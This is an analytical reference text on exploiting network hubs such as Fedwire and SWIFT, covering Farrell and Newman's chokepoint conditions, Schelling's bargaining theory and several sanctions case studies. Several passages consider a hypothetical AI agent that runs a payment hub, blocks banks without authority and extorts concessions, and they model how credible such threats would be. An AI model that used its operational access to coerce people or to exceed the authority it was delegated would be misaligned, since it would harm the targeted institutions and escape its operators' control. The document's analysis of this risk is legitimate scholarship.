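# Institutional and legal preconditions for exploiting a network position

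## What a network position is, and what a state adds to it

Money, data and goods travel through networks in which some members matter far more than others. A bank that settles payments for thousands of other banks, for example, is more central than one that sends a few transfers a day to a single partner. Political scientists and economists have long asked whether a central position gives its holder power over everybody else, and what the holder needs besides the position. The economist Albert Hirschman gave an early answer in 1945. As the supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts, he argued that a large state steers commerce towards smaller partners and then exploits the resulting dependence. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the argument from pairs of trading partners to whole networks.

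They also argued that a state can coerce others from a central point only if it has jurisdiction over that point and domestic institutions able to use it. These conditions now bear on a case they did not consider: AI systems that help run such networks but have no legal authority.

### Hubs and how they form

A network consists of nodes (banks, ports, computers) and the ties between them. A hub is a point that a large share of the traffic passes through and that is hard to avoid. A network can carry a lot of traffic without having a hub. Farrell and Newman point out that the international oil market, though huge, is too diversified to have a single point of control.

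Fedwire, the US system for large payments between banks, shows how lopsided a real network can be. In *The Topology of Interbank Payment Flows*, Soramäki, Bech and colleagues (2006) mapped its traffic for the first quarter of 2004, drawing a tie from one commercial bank to another whenever the first paid the second that day. On the first day, the network had over 6,600 banks and more than 70,000 ties. The largest ties, which together carried 75% of the value, linked just 66 banks, and 25 of those formed a tightly connected core. Almost half of all banks paid four others or fewer on a typical day, while the busiest paid about 1,900. The figures are two decades old, so they are a better guide to the general pattern than to today's banks.

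This map leaves out another hub, the Federal Reserve. The US central bank operates Fedwire, so every participant connects to it. Customers of a failed core bank can look for another bank, but no payment can go through Fedwire if the Federal Reserve stops operating it.

Barabási and Albert (1999), in *Emergence of scaling in random networks*, offered a simple model of how hubs arise. Nodes join a network one at a time, and each newcomer picks its partners with a probability proportional to the number of ties they already have, so a node with twenty ties is twice as likely to attract the newcomer as a node with ten. Over time, the share of nodes with *k* ties follows a power law, falling in proportion to *k*^−γ. The exponent γ lay between 2.1 and 4 in the networks they examined. The model needed both growth and the preference for well-connected partners to produce a stable power law.

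For payments sent over Fedwire, Soramäki and colleagues estimated an exponent of 2.11 among banks with more than ten ties. At that value, a bank with 100 ties is only about four times as rare as a bank with 50. If the same number of ties had formed at random, nearly every bank would have had close to the average of 15, and almost none would have been hubs.

The model assumes that newcomers prefer popular nodes without explaining why. Farrell and Newman give several reasons. A service is often worth more to each user when more people already use it. A common centre makes it easier to deal with many partners, and central nodes gain information that others want access to. Once a hub exists, even a rival with a better service has to persuade many users to move together. Businesses built card schemes, clearing houses and the bank-messaging cooperative SWIFT for efficiency or profit, and governments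 later found political uses for some of them.

### The chokepoint effect and its two conditions

Anyone who can read a hub's traffic learns a good deal about who deals with whom, an advantage that Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The chokepoint effect, the ability to deny others the use of a hub or to penalise them for using it, is more important for coercion. A country that shuts a rival out of a payment hub interferes with the rival's trade with everyone who pays through that hub, including countries with no part in the quarrel, whereas banning the rival's exports from its own market would deprive the rival of only one customer.

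The effect lasts only as long as the hub is hard to avoid. Before the First World War, Britain had a near monopoly over the communications infrastructure of international trade and drew up plans to use it against its adversaries. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

Farrell and Newman's first condition is that a state must have "physical or legal jurisdiction over hub nodes". Jurisdiction means recognised legal authority to give orders to a person, company or facility. The second condition is that the state must have suitable legal and regulatory institutions, which in practice means laws that permit the order and an agency able to write and enforce it. Weak regulators, domestic opposition or privacy law can prevent a government from using a hub in its jurisdiction. Their main example of this in finance is the European Union, which has fragmented regulatory instruments and no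 counterpart to the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers most US sanctions.

This account is persuasive, but its evidence is narrow. Farrell and Newman describe their two case histories, of financial messaging and the internet, as a plausibility probe, and the would-be coercers in both are all states or the EU. Comparing them can show that a government with the right agency can exploit a hub more effectively than a government without one, but it reveals little about what someone with access to a network's machinery could do without a government's backing. Farrell and Newman come closest to addressing this when they remark that states outside the privileged few "may still be able to play a disruptive role".

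The word "physical" in the first condition is also imprecise, as is "effective jurisdiction", the phrase used in the abstract that Farrell posted. A state clearly has some power over a hub whose machines stand on its soil. But an engineer with the right password also has a kind of physical control, which nobody would call jurisdiction. A better term for the engineer's control is operational access, the practical ability to run, alter or stop a system, with or without the right to do so.

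### Stopping, ordering and bargaining

A payment hub like Fedwire has one operator and several thousand member banks. Four parties might be able to stop a member's payments: the treasury of the hub's home country, a rogue employee on the operations desk, a criminal who has stolen an administrator's credentials, and an AI agent the operator has put in charge of running the system.

Stopping the flow requires only operational access and can happen by accident. On 24 February 2021, an outage hit all 14 of the Federal Reserve's services, including Fedwire, without any threat to the banks or demand on them. Somebody had mistakenly triggered an automated maintenance process during business hours (Banking Dive, 2021). Fedwire went down at around 12:40 p.m. and was back by 3:15 p.m. (Associated Press, 2021).

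Giving an order is different, and among the four only the treasury can do it. Its officials may have no login to the hub and no idea how the software works, but they can write to the operator, whose staff then block the payments and keep blocking them. The order also applies to the backup site and to whoever replaces the staff on duty. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), which applies Farrell and Newman's framework to the most advanced AI models, gives a recent example of a government using such authority, a US directive of June 2026 that it describes as "a chokepoint being closed". The employee, the criminal and the AI agent have to block the payments themselves and keep their access while the operator tries to remove it.

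Neither ability amounts to leverage, which is the power to get a specific concession from someone by threatening harm or promising relief. The member bank has to know what the coercer wants, expect harm if it refuses, and expect the harm to end, or never to begin, if it gives way. The 2021 outage involved disruption without leverage. A legal order can also fail to create leverage. If a treasury cuts a bank off for good, whatever the bank does next, it has punished the bank but removed its reason to concede.

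Farrell and Newman mostly explain who can deny access. They defer to older research on statecraft, credibility and the help of allies on whether denial then changes the target's behaviour. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, Clayton and colleagues (2026) have since modelled that further step. The coercer in their model is a state, as it is for Farrell and Newman, and this dominant state coordinates threats across several economic relationships to extract concessions.

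### A working list

A treasury backs its threats with several things that are easy to overlook because governments normally have them. The list below is this reference's own tool for comparing cases, not Farrell and Newman's. An actor that lacks an item may find a substitute.

- **Authority over the operator:** the people who run the hub must obey, or at least believe that they must.
- **Knowledge of whom to target:** the coercer can tell which member to press and what that member stands to lose.
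- **Power to punish evasion:** the coercer can make it costly to go round the block or to help somebody else do so.
- **Ability to promise and deliver relief:** the target can expect the harm to stop once it complies.
- **Protection against retaliation:** the coercer can survive what the target, the operator and the police do next.

Suppose now that each of the four parties wants something from one member bank, say a payment or the closure of a customer's account.

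| | Treasury | Rogue employee | Criminal with stolen access | AI agent running operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over the operator | Yes, within its jurisdiction | None | None | None of its own; carries out tasks the operator delegates |
| Knowledge of whom to target | Agency staff, plus hub records it can demand | Whatever the job gives access to | Whatever the stolen account gives access to | Potentially all the hub's traffic |
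| Power to punish evasion | Fines, prosecution, exclusion of helpers | More blocking, while access lasts | More blocking, while access lasts | More blocking, while access lasts, and probably faster |
| Ability to promise and deliver relief | Can lift the order; a later government may reverse this | Can restore service until the operator revokes access | Same, unless only the criminal can undo the damage | Can restore service until the operator revokes access |
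| Protection against retaliation | Courts, police and armed forces; other states can still hit back | Almost none | Distance and anonymity | Nobody to arrest; the operator can cut it off |

The treasury has all five, but each is imperfect. It can promise sanctions relief, but the next government may not keep that promise. For example, in May 2018 the United States announced its withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions. A powerful state can also face retaliation. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025) argues that other countries have begun to use the same kinds of economic coercion against the United States that it had used against them.

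The treasury's advantage over the others looks greatest when the blocked bank tries to evade the block. If the bank asks another member to send payments on its behalf, the treasury can fine or exclude that member too, and the threat of this will deter most members. The employee, the criminal and the AI agent can only block the other member as well, if they notice the evasion. Each extra block causes more disruption and gives the operator more reason to look for the source.

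The employee and the criminal have much the same access but very different prospects. The employer knows the employee's name and address, while a criminal in another country may never face a court. Concealment therefore gives the criminal some of what a treasury gets from its police. But a target has little reason to trust a promise from a stranger whom nobody can find or hold to account.

The AI agent is harder to classify. It may have the widest operational access of the four and the best view of the traffic. Staff who are used to acting on its output might carry out a block without asking who had decided on it, and until someone did ask, the agent would in effect have authority it had not been given. The police cannot arrest it, but its operator can withdraw its access at will, and regulators may make that easier still. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern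 AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests several possible rules, including compulsory registration of the wallets that agents control, caps on what those wallets can spend, and powers, prepared in advance, to deny agents service in high-risk situations.

An AI agent in charge of a whole hub is still hypothetical. At the bank BNY, an agent can read a client's query about an unsettled transfer, pull the records and draft a reply, which a human manager reviews before it goes out, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026). *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, examines a more consequential use, which is how generative AI could help manage the cash that banks need for large real-time payments. The IMF, in a note on agentic AI in payments, says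 adoption is at an early stage and expects such systems to become more relevant.

Human review may not keep pace with AI agents. Banking Exchange cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey that found 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI, though many current applications are in lower-risk areas. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking forum that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes "is unlikely to be realistic", as FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reported.

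The question is whether an AI with operational access to a hub, but no legal authority, sanctions office or police, could use that position to win concessions or could only interrupt the flow until somebody removed it.

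## What bargaining theory says a threat needs when no court enforces the deal

Suppose someone with access to a payment hub blocks a member bank and offers to lift the block for a fee. No court will enforce that deal if the bank pays and the block stays. Governments often bargain with one another in much the same position, and since the 1950s economists and political scientists have worked out what a threat needs to succeed there. Most of their examples are wars and trade disputes, but the logic applies to anyone who can do harm and wants something in return for stopping.

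### Deterring and compelling

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that bargaining strength often comes from giving up freedom of choice. He gave the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. With the forfeit, any higher price would cost him more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who knows about the bet can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

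Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener somewhat worse off, and once the target has refused, the threatener has nothing left to gain from it. A target who sees this will ignore the threat unless the threatener has committed itself to acting, for example by staking its reputation or by handing the matter to an agent with instructions to go ahead regardless.

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished deterrence, which keeps somebody from acting, from what he called compellence, which makes somebody act. To deter, one can lay a minefield and wait, but to compel, one usually has to start doing the harm, set a deadline, make clear how much compliance is enough, and stop once the target complies. In June 1945 French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied policy. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French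 army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley, and it left. The demand was definite, Truman could check whether the French had complied, and he could end the harm by letting the supplies through.

An irreversible harm is much less useful for bargaining. Schelling recalls a film in which a pirate captain puts a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The mate laughs, because a dead captive can't tell them anything and the captive knows it. By the same logic, someone who can delay a bank's payments can make a better threat than someone who can only destroy its records.

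Deterring a target is easier than forcing it to act. A coercer who says "revoke my access and the payments stop" only has to be ready to act, while one who says "pay by Friday" has to act and keep acting. Schelling thought the target's best defence against deterrence was to do the forbidden thing before anyone could make the threat. If a hub operator revokes a suspect login at once, the coercer has nothing left to deter. Schelling also pointed out that a kidnapper who cannot reach the family cannot collect a ransom. Similarly, someone who can stop a bank's payments cannot collect from the bank without a way to send it a message.

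*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam, two of his main cases. If that is right, those cases are poor evidence for his account. The distinction between deterring and compelling still holds logically, but it doesn't establish how often either succeeds.

### The promise inside a threat

Every coercive threat needs what Schelling calls an assurance that the threat won't be carried out if the target complies. A sentry who warns an intruder that he will shoot at the next step also has to convince the intruder that he won't shoot if the intruder stops. This assurance is easy to believe because each minute the sentry holds his fire confirms it. Someone who demands money has a harder time giving an assurance, because nothing obvious prevents a second demand after the first payment. Schelling notes that ordinary blackmailers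 have trouble with their assurances.

Some simple arithmetic shows what this distrust costs the coercer. Let *H* be the harm, *a* the target's chance of suffering it after refusing, and *b* its chance of suffering it even after paying. Refusal then costs *aH* on average, while giving way costs the concession *R* plus *bH*. The target does better by paying only if

*R* < *H*(*a* − *b*)

If a target that refuses a demand faces a 0.8 chance of a harm of 1,000, the most it will pay depends on *b*, the chance that the harm follows even after payment. It will pay up to 700 if *b* is 0.1, up to 200 if *b* is 0.6, and nothing if *b* is 0.8, because paying then no longer reduces the risk. The coercer can do the same damage in each case and is just as likely to do it after a refusal, but the target trusts it less as *b* rises.

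A position at a hub mainly affects *H*, the harm that occurs before somebody restores service. *Artificial Intelligence* notes that many inputs to AI hardware are such a small part of the final cost that a higher price barely matters, so the main danger is losing the input altogether. Being cut off from a payment hub is likewise far worse than paying a higher fee. But if the operator's staff can restore service within an hour, a coercer has little to bargain with, even at a very central hub.

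Conceding can also harm the target beyond the sum demanded. Schelling observed that giving way to a compellent threat is usually conspicuous. A bank that has visibly paid once may attract other extortionists. But the formula assumes that the target cares only about its average loss. A bank that would go bankrupt after a week without payments might sensibly pay more than the formula allows.

### Why it helps to be open to a lawsuit

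Textbooks count the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. The right is useful because a company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow. Schelling explained it as "the power to make a promise". A contractor with no assets lacks that power in practice, even if the law grants it, because losing a case would cost him nothing.

His starkest example is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would promise not to inform on him, but once free would have good reason to inform. Both may look for a way to make the promise binding and not find one.

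A coercer may have to commit itself to both a threat and a promise. In one of Schelling's two-player games, a threat alone fails because the player who gave in could then be exploited. The threatening player has to commit itself to doing harm if the other refuses and to holding back if the other complies, even though in each case it would prefer to do the opposite.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would leave both sides better off. One of his answers, the commitment problem, rests on the same difficulty. Such a settlement exists, but at least one side would have reason to break it, and nobody can stop it from doing so. He compares this to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would like best of all to shoot the other in the back. Without a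 sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Dealing with each other repeatedly does not help, because the victim of the first betrayal cannot retaliate.

The problem also arises when one side is growing stronger, as some illustrative numbers for Fearon's model show. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, and each gives every year 0.9 of the weight of the year before. The rising state would win a war with a probability of 0.3 today, but 0.7 from next year. War would cost the declining state 2. Once the rising state is stronger, it will claim 0.9 of the prize every year. Even if the rising state concedes the whole prize this year, the declining state can expect a total of only 1.9 from peace, against 5 from fighting now. Both would do better than war under a permanent split of 0.6 to the declining state and 0.4 to the rising one, but the rising state cannot bind itself to keep to it.

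Concessions at a hub can create the same problem. An operator that pays off a coercer loses only money, but one that grants wider access puts the coercer in a stronger position to demand more, and the coercer cannot credibly promise not to.

Powell (2006) warned that "commitment problem" can become a catch-all label for any conflict between parties who cannot bind themselves, and argued that one basic mechanism underlies Fearon's three kinds of case. The label is informative only if one can say what would tempt a party to cheat and what it would lose by cheating.

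### When a coercer keeps its word

What a coercer usually stands to lose is its reputation. Let π be the profit it makes in each period for as long as targets trust it, and *g* the one-off gain from cheating, for example by taking a bank's money and leaving the block in place. After that nobody trusts it and the profits end. Let δ be the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, and *s* the chance that somebody shuts it down in any given period. Since it has to survive to collect a future profit, the effective weight is β = δ(1 − *s*). The profits at risk are βπ + β²π + β³π and so on, which add up to βπ/(1 − β). The coercer keeps its word if

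*g* ≤ βπ/(1 − β)

Let *g* be 150, π be 100 and δ be 0.9. If nobody can shut the coercer down, *s* is 0 and its future profits are worth 900, so it keeps its word. At *s* = 0.4, β falls to 0.54 and the future profits are worth about 117, less than the 150 it gains by cheating, so it cheats. The coercer starts to cheat once the chance of a shutdown exceeds one in three per period.

A target that expects the coercer to be gone soon will assume a high *b* and offer little. Tougher enforcement therefore reduces what extortion can earn, but it also gives the remaining extortionists more reason to cheat targets who pay.

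A treasury can expect to exist next year, even if the officials who made the promise have left office, while a rogue employee may have only days. For an AI agent, *s* depends largely on how soon its operator withdraws its access. If the operator shuts the agent down and installs a new version of the same model, it is unclear whether targets would treat the replacement as the same party with the same record or as a stranger.

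Schelling pointed out that pledging one's reputation works only if outsiders can learn both the original offer and the final outcome. A bank that has paid an extortionist has good reason to keep quiet about it, which makes it harder for an extortionist who keeps his word to become known for it.

### Hostages, escrow and private judges

A coercer with a short future can still make a believable promise if it puts something at risk now. States once exchanged hostages for this purpose. Schelling's kidnap victim could commit a crime in front of his captor, who could then expose the crime if the victim talked. A cash bond works the same way. In the example with *s* = 0.4, a deposit of 33 that the coercer would forfeit by cheating is enough to keep it honest, because the deposit raises its total possible loss to 150. But the coercer has to own something that somebody else can take away.

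Breaking a deal into small steps can replace a bond. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross provided the other does, Schelling suggests that they pay in small instalments, so that neither risks more than one instalment. A blocked bank could similarly pay for each day its payments go through. That would suit a continuing service, but not a secret that the coercer can publish only once.

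With escrow, a third party holds the money, passes it on if the coercer delivers, and returns it if the harm occurs anyway. Because the target no longer pays for relief it doesn't get, the most it will offer rises to *H*(*a* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.6, that is 500 instead of 200, even if the coercer is no more reliable than before. The coercer should also become more reliable, since it now loses the payment if it cheats. But escrow doesn't protect the target from a new demand after the money changes hands. And because a law-abiding agent would refuse to hold an extortion payment, the parties would need a go-between who is willing to break the law and still won't cheat them.

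The best-known example of private enforcement comes from medieval trade. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) modelled the law merchant, a commercial code applied by private judges, drawing partly on the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. The judges could do little to a merchant who had gone home, but they could make it difficult for him to trade again.

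The model begins with a community in which everybody knows who has cheated. Suppose two honest traders gain 1 each, while a cheat gains 2 from an honest partner, who loses 1. Traders can then sustain honest trade if they give the next deal at least half the weight of the present one. This holds even if the same two traders never meet again, because the next honest trader will punish the cheat.

Keeping everybody in a large community informed would cost too much, and in the model the judges solve this problem. A trader asks the judge about a prospective partner before dealing with him, and only those who have asked can bring a complaint later. This gives each trader a selfish reason to check records, and because traders check, a trader loses by ignoring a judgment.

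Historians have challenged this account of the fairs. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced the contracts there. Ogilvie and Carus (2014) reject the broader view that private arrangements successfully replaced public authority in past societies. The judges are a weak point even within the theory. Milgrom and colleagues considered a judge who threatens to ruin an honest trader's reputation unless the trader pays a bribe, and showed that the system can survive some of these threats. Guha, in *Collusion at Champagne*, argues that their model is vulnerable to collusion.

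The mathematics shows that enforcement without police is possible. The historical evidence is weaker, because the most famous example may have had a public authority behind it all along. Honest traders also wanted the fairs to continue, but an extortionist's victims want it to honor the current deal and then go out of business, so they have little reason to maintain a system that certifies its good conduct.

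### Joining threats together

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, extend the logic of reputation to a dominant state, which they call a hegemon. In their model, firms order inputs from suppliers and pay after delivery, so a firm can keep the goods and refuse to pay in full. Suppliers respond by refusing all its later orders. A supplier therefore accepts an order only if the firm would lose at least as much in future business as it would gain by cheating.

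Suppose a firm could gain 60 by cheating a chip supplier and 20 by defaulting on a bank, and that losing either relationship would cost it 50. The bank will deal with the firm, but the chip supplier will turn down the order. If the two agree that cheating either of them means losing both, the firm would do best to cheat both or neither. Cheating both would gain it 80 and cost it 100, so the joint threat keeps the firm honest and the chip supplier can accept the order.

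The hegemon organises such threats and offers each firm a contract that combines the joint threat with demands, such as a payment or an end to purchases from a rival country. The firm accepts if the contract leaves it no worse off. Clayton and colleagues define the hegemon's micro-power as the largest loss it can impose on the firm before the firm refuses, and show that joining every available threat always maximises this power.

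They define macro-power as the value to the hegemon of what the firms then do, including the effects on others. Their example is the American demand that European companies stop buying equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. If the equipment is more useful when more firms adopt it, each European firm that drops it makes it less attractive to firms that the United States cannot pressure.

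Coercion looks surprisingly mild in this basic version, since the target accepts voluntarily and what it gives up comes out of a gain that the threat creates. An extension covers cutting off a firm for rejecting the contract, which is closer to the chokepoint effect. Maggiori (2026) illustrates the use of threats with ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which relies on American suppliers. The US government wants ASML to stop selling to Chinese customers, and its threat is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

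Some of the model's assumptions fit only a state or something very like one. Only the hegemon can coordinate the suppliers' threats and make take-it-or-leave-it offers across its network. The model also runs forever, with no chance that the hegemon is removed, which amounts to setting *s* at zero. However, the hegemon needs no legal control over the foreign target. In the basic version it does not command even its own firms, which accept its contracts only if they find them worthwhile. It also cannot commit to the contracts it will offer in future.

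The threat therefore requires separate companies to refuse the same customer when the coercer wants them to. Governments can require this by law, and a cartel might manage it for a time. An AI running a single hub has no second relationship to add to its threat. AI agents at several companies could in principle act together, but each agent's operator would have to let the refusals stand.

### What only evidence can settle

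These models show which quantities matter, but not their values. They also allow more than one outcome. In a repeated game, honest dealing can last if the future matters enough to the traders, but universal cheating can also last in the same game because nobody gains by being the only honest trader. Schelling regarded the question of who can commit, and how, as mainly "an empirical and institutional one".

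Ransomware groups and pirates cannot take their victims to court, but records of their dealings can show how often payment brought relief. There is more uncertainty about an AI, because its access to a hub does not show how much it would give up now for a later gain, or whether it has stable preferences of that kind at all, and the law may not recognise a bargain it makes.

The target's beliefs matter as much as the coercer's real intentions. In the earlier example, the bank faces a harm of 1,000, with a 0.8 chance that the harm follows a refusal. If the coercer demands 300 and is fairly reliable, so that *b*, the chance that the harm follows even after payment, is 0.1, paying would cut the bank's expected loss from 800 to 400. But if the bank believes that *b* is 0.6, it expects to lose 900 by paying, so it refuses.

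## Case comparisons of hubs with different institutions behind them

The bargaining models assume that a coercer can shut somebody out of a hub. To find out when a government can do this, Farrell and Newman compared the internet with the system banks use to message one another about payments. Both networks are centred on the United States and its allies, and both matter to counterterrorism and to efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Many people also thought both were decentralised, which made them a good place to look for power that others had missed.

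In finance, the United States and its allies could require hub operators to hand over information and to cut customers off. On the internet, the United States could require them to hand over information, but it had no institutions for demanding that they exclude other countries. Farrell and Newman therefore expected both the panopticon and chokepoint effects in finance, provided the allies agreed, and only the panopticon effect on the internet, with or without their agreement. The United States has the same economy and army in both cases, so neither can explain a difference between the networks.

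### SWIFT and Iran

SWIFT carries payment instructions, not the money itself. European and American banks built it in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

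In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company and telling the authorities to ask the banks instead. It resisted government pressure for much of the decade.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could lawfully subpoena SWIFT, legally requiring it to produce records. SWIFT secretly complied. The subpoenas were especially hard to resist because SWIFT kept a duplicate set of its records at a data centre in Virginia. Some Europeans later objected on civil-liberties grounds, but the dominant parties in EU politics quietly accepted the programme as long as the US shared what it found. Unlike the Task Force, the Treasury could compel SWIFT, which is good evidence that jurisdiction matters, though the attacks may also have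 made SWIFT's managers more willing to help.

The first exclusions came a decade later. In January 2012 a private campaign group, United Against Nuclear Iran, wrote to SWIFT complaining that Iran used the system to finance a nuclear weapons programme. The group had no authority over SWIFT, but governments soon acted. On 2 February the US Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the US government impose sanctions on SWIFT if it kept serving Iranian banks. In March the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving a list of Iranian institutions, and SWIFT disconnected them.

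Lifting Iran's exclusion from SWIFT became part of the 2015 nuclear agreement, so the exclusion gave the United States and Europe something to trade. It is harder to say how much the exclusion contributed to the deal, because Iran faced many other sanctions at the time. Farrell and Newman quote Iran's foreign minister as saying that the deal would be "made or broken" by Washington's choice to lift or keep "the sanctions", but he did not single out SWIFT in that remark.

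In 2018 the United States left the agreement and threatened to bring back the SWIFT restrictions, but the EU resisted. SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions and publicly maintained that it did so to protect the stability of the financial system.

This episode fits Farrell and Newman's prediction badly. They expected the chokepoint effect in finance only if the allies agreed, and they thought Washington might struggle against concerted European opposition because SWIFT is mainly in Europe. In this case, SWIFT's location mattered less than what it stood to lose. One could defend the prediction by treating any power to punish the operator as jurisdiction, since the United States could punish SWIFT. The first condition would then come close to saying that a state can coerce others through a hub when it can coerce the hub.

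The second exclusion also achieved less than the first. Drezner (2020) observed in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* that the Trump administration's financial sanctions had won no concessions from Iran, although the threat to penalise foreign firms had worked on America's European allies. In an interview for Wilson Quarterly's *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (2020), Newman pointed out that the United States had consulted its allies before the 2015 agreement but did not try to after leaving it. Iran also had a new reason to distrust any offer of sanctions relief, because the United States had just withdrawn the relief it had promised.

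### The internet

Engineers designed the internet to route around blockages, but its traffic came to depend on relatively few places. About 300 cables carry 97% of the traffic between continents. Farrell and Newman cite an estimate that 70% of the world's web traffic goes through Amazon's data centres in Northern Virginia.

The US government used this position to collect data, which Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency (NSA), called "a home game for us". Under a programme called PRISM, the government could legally compel technology companies to hand over records on people outside the United States. The NSA also copied traffic in bulk at internet exchange points and at the stations where undersea cables come ashore.

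The US government had fewer ways to order anybody off the internet. In the 1990s the Clinton administration chose to let internet firms largely regulate themselves, and a 1996 law protected them from liability for what their users posted. ICANN, the non-profit body that manages domain names, had a contract with the Department of Commerce that gave the government an implicit veto. But the veto was mainly a safeguard against other states taking control of ICANN, and the government gave it up in 2016. When a US official wanted Twitter to stay online during protests in Iran in 2009, the official could only ask the company to postpone a technical shutdown, and even that request was controversial.

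Farrell and Newman attribute the restraint partly to the missing institutions and partly to a belief, shared by several administrations, that an open internet served American interests. The two explanations are hard to separate, but one detail in their account supports the second. US sanctions already applied to technology companies, and the US government wrote exemptions so that those companies could support openness in countries such as Iran. If it needed exemptions to keep services available, it must have had some legal power to cut them off.

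### Observing and disrupting without jurisdiction

Farrell and Newman say that a state needs "physical or legal jurisdiction" to exploit a hub in general. Their condition for surveillance is worded more loosely, since they say that states with "physical access to or jurisdiction over hub nodes" can obtain the information passing through them.

Under the NSA's PRISM program, companies received demands for data and had to comply. The agency also tapped the connections through which Google reconciled data held in different countries, without the company's knowledge or consent. The tapping didn't require anyone at Google to obey an order, but it still relied on a government to pay for the operation and protect the people who carried it out.

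Disrupting a network can require even less. In 2008 a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables near Egypt, and large parts of the Middle East and South Asia lost their internet connections. Farrell and Newman were thinking of states when they remarked that others may still be able to disrupt a network, but the remark could also cover this kind of harm.

A rogue employee or an AI agent with operational access could meet Farrell and Newman's looser condition for surveillance, and could certainly disrupt a network. Excluding Iran's banks required more, because SWIFT's staff had to knowingly block the listed institutions for years while keeping everyone else's messages moving. Someone without authority might start such a block, but the staff would have good reason to undo it once they noticed. Farrell and Newman's cases still cannot rule out that an unauthorized block could win a concession, because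 the would-be coercers in them are all governments.

### Europe's attempt to go round the dollar

The internet case leaves open whether Washington was unable or unwilling to exclude others. Europe's response to the 2018 sanctions is more informative, because European governments clearly wanted to keep trading with Iran and SWIFT was in their territory. But as Farrell and Newman explain, the EU could direct SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously on formal sanctions, and then only under American prodding. Without an equivalent of OFAC, it also had few ways to influence banks outside Europe.

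In January 2019 France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up INSTEX, a channel meant to let firms trade with Iran without sending money across the border or needing an American bank. A European company that bought Iranian goods would pay a European company that sold medicine to Iran, and a partner body in Iran would match up the payments on the other side.

INSTEX completed a single transaction, in 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023, blaming Iran for obstructing it. The design also had weaknesses. INSTEX bypassed the banks by matching payments, which works only if goods flow in both directions. But a European company with business in the United States had good reason not to buy from Iran, because American penalties applied to foreign firms that dealt with Iran, however they paid.

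De Goede and Westermeier (2022) argue in *Infrastructural Geopolitics* that payment systems are not passive tools of whoever already has power, and that INSTEX made it more likely that international payments will eventually split into several competing routes. That may happen among larger economies with more trade to send through a new channel, but INSTEX did little for Iran.

### China's rare earths before and after the licensing laws

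Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. China mines most of the world's supply and refines over 90% of it. It has dominated the trade for years, under both weak and strong institutions, so we can compare what it achieved with each from much the same position.

In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim, and Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped, although Beijing announced no ban. Japan released the captain within days. Drezner counts the episode among the rare cases where China appears to have used such leverage successfully, but the release came before a shortage could do much damage to Japanese factories, so it is hard to attribute Japan's decision to the shortage.

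The longer-term results were poor for China. Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, studied the embargo because it looked like a best case for effective sanctions, and found that buyers and sellers adjusted in ways that limited the cost to Japan. One reason, according to *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*, an article on the advocacy site Human Progress, was that Beijing could not police thousands of small miners. Magnet makers also learned to use less of the metals, and prices spiked in 2011 but quickly fell back. China also restricted supplies to the whole world in this period, and *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* finds that this prompted foreign industries to develop new technology. The new technology may have left those industries better off.

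China then built the legal framework it had lacked. An export-control law took effect in December 2020, and in 2024 Beijing published a notice prohibiting most sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, three metals important to chips and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare earths. In October it announced controls on five more and rules covering products made abroad with Chinese rare earths.

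Licensing solves several of the problems of 2010. An exporter who ships without a licence breaks a published law, so officials no longer depend on quiet instructions to miners and customs posts. The ministry also learns from applications who buys what. Because officials decide case by case, they can allow sales to one customer while refusing another, or grant more licences as a reward.

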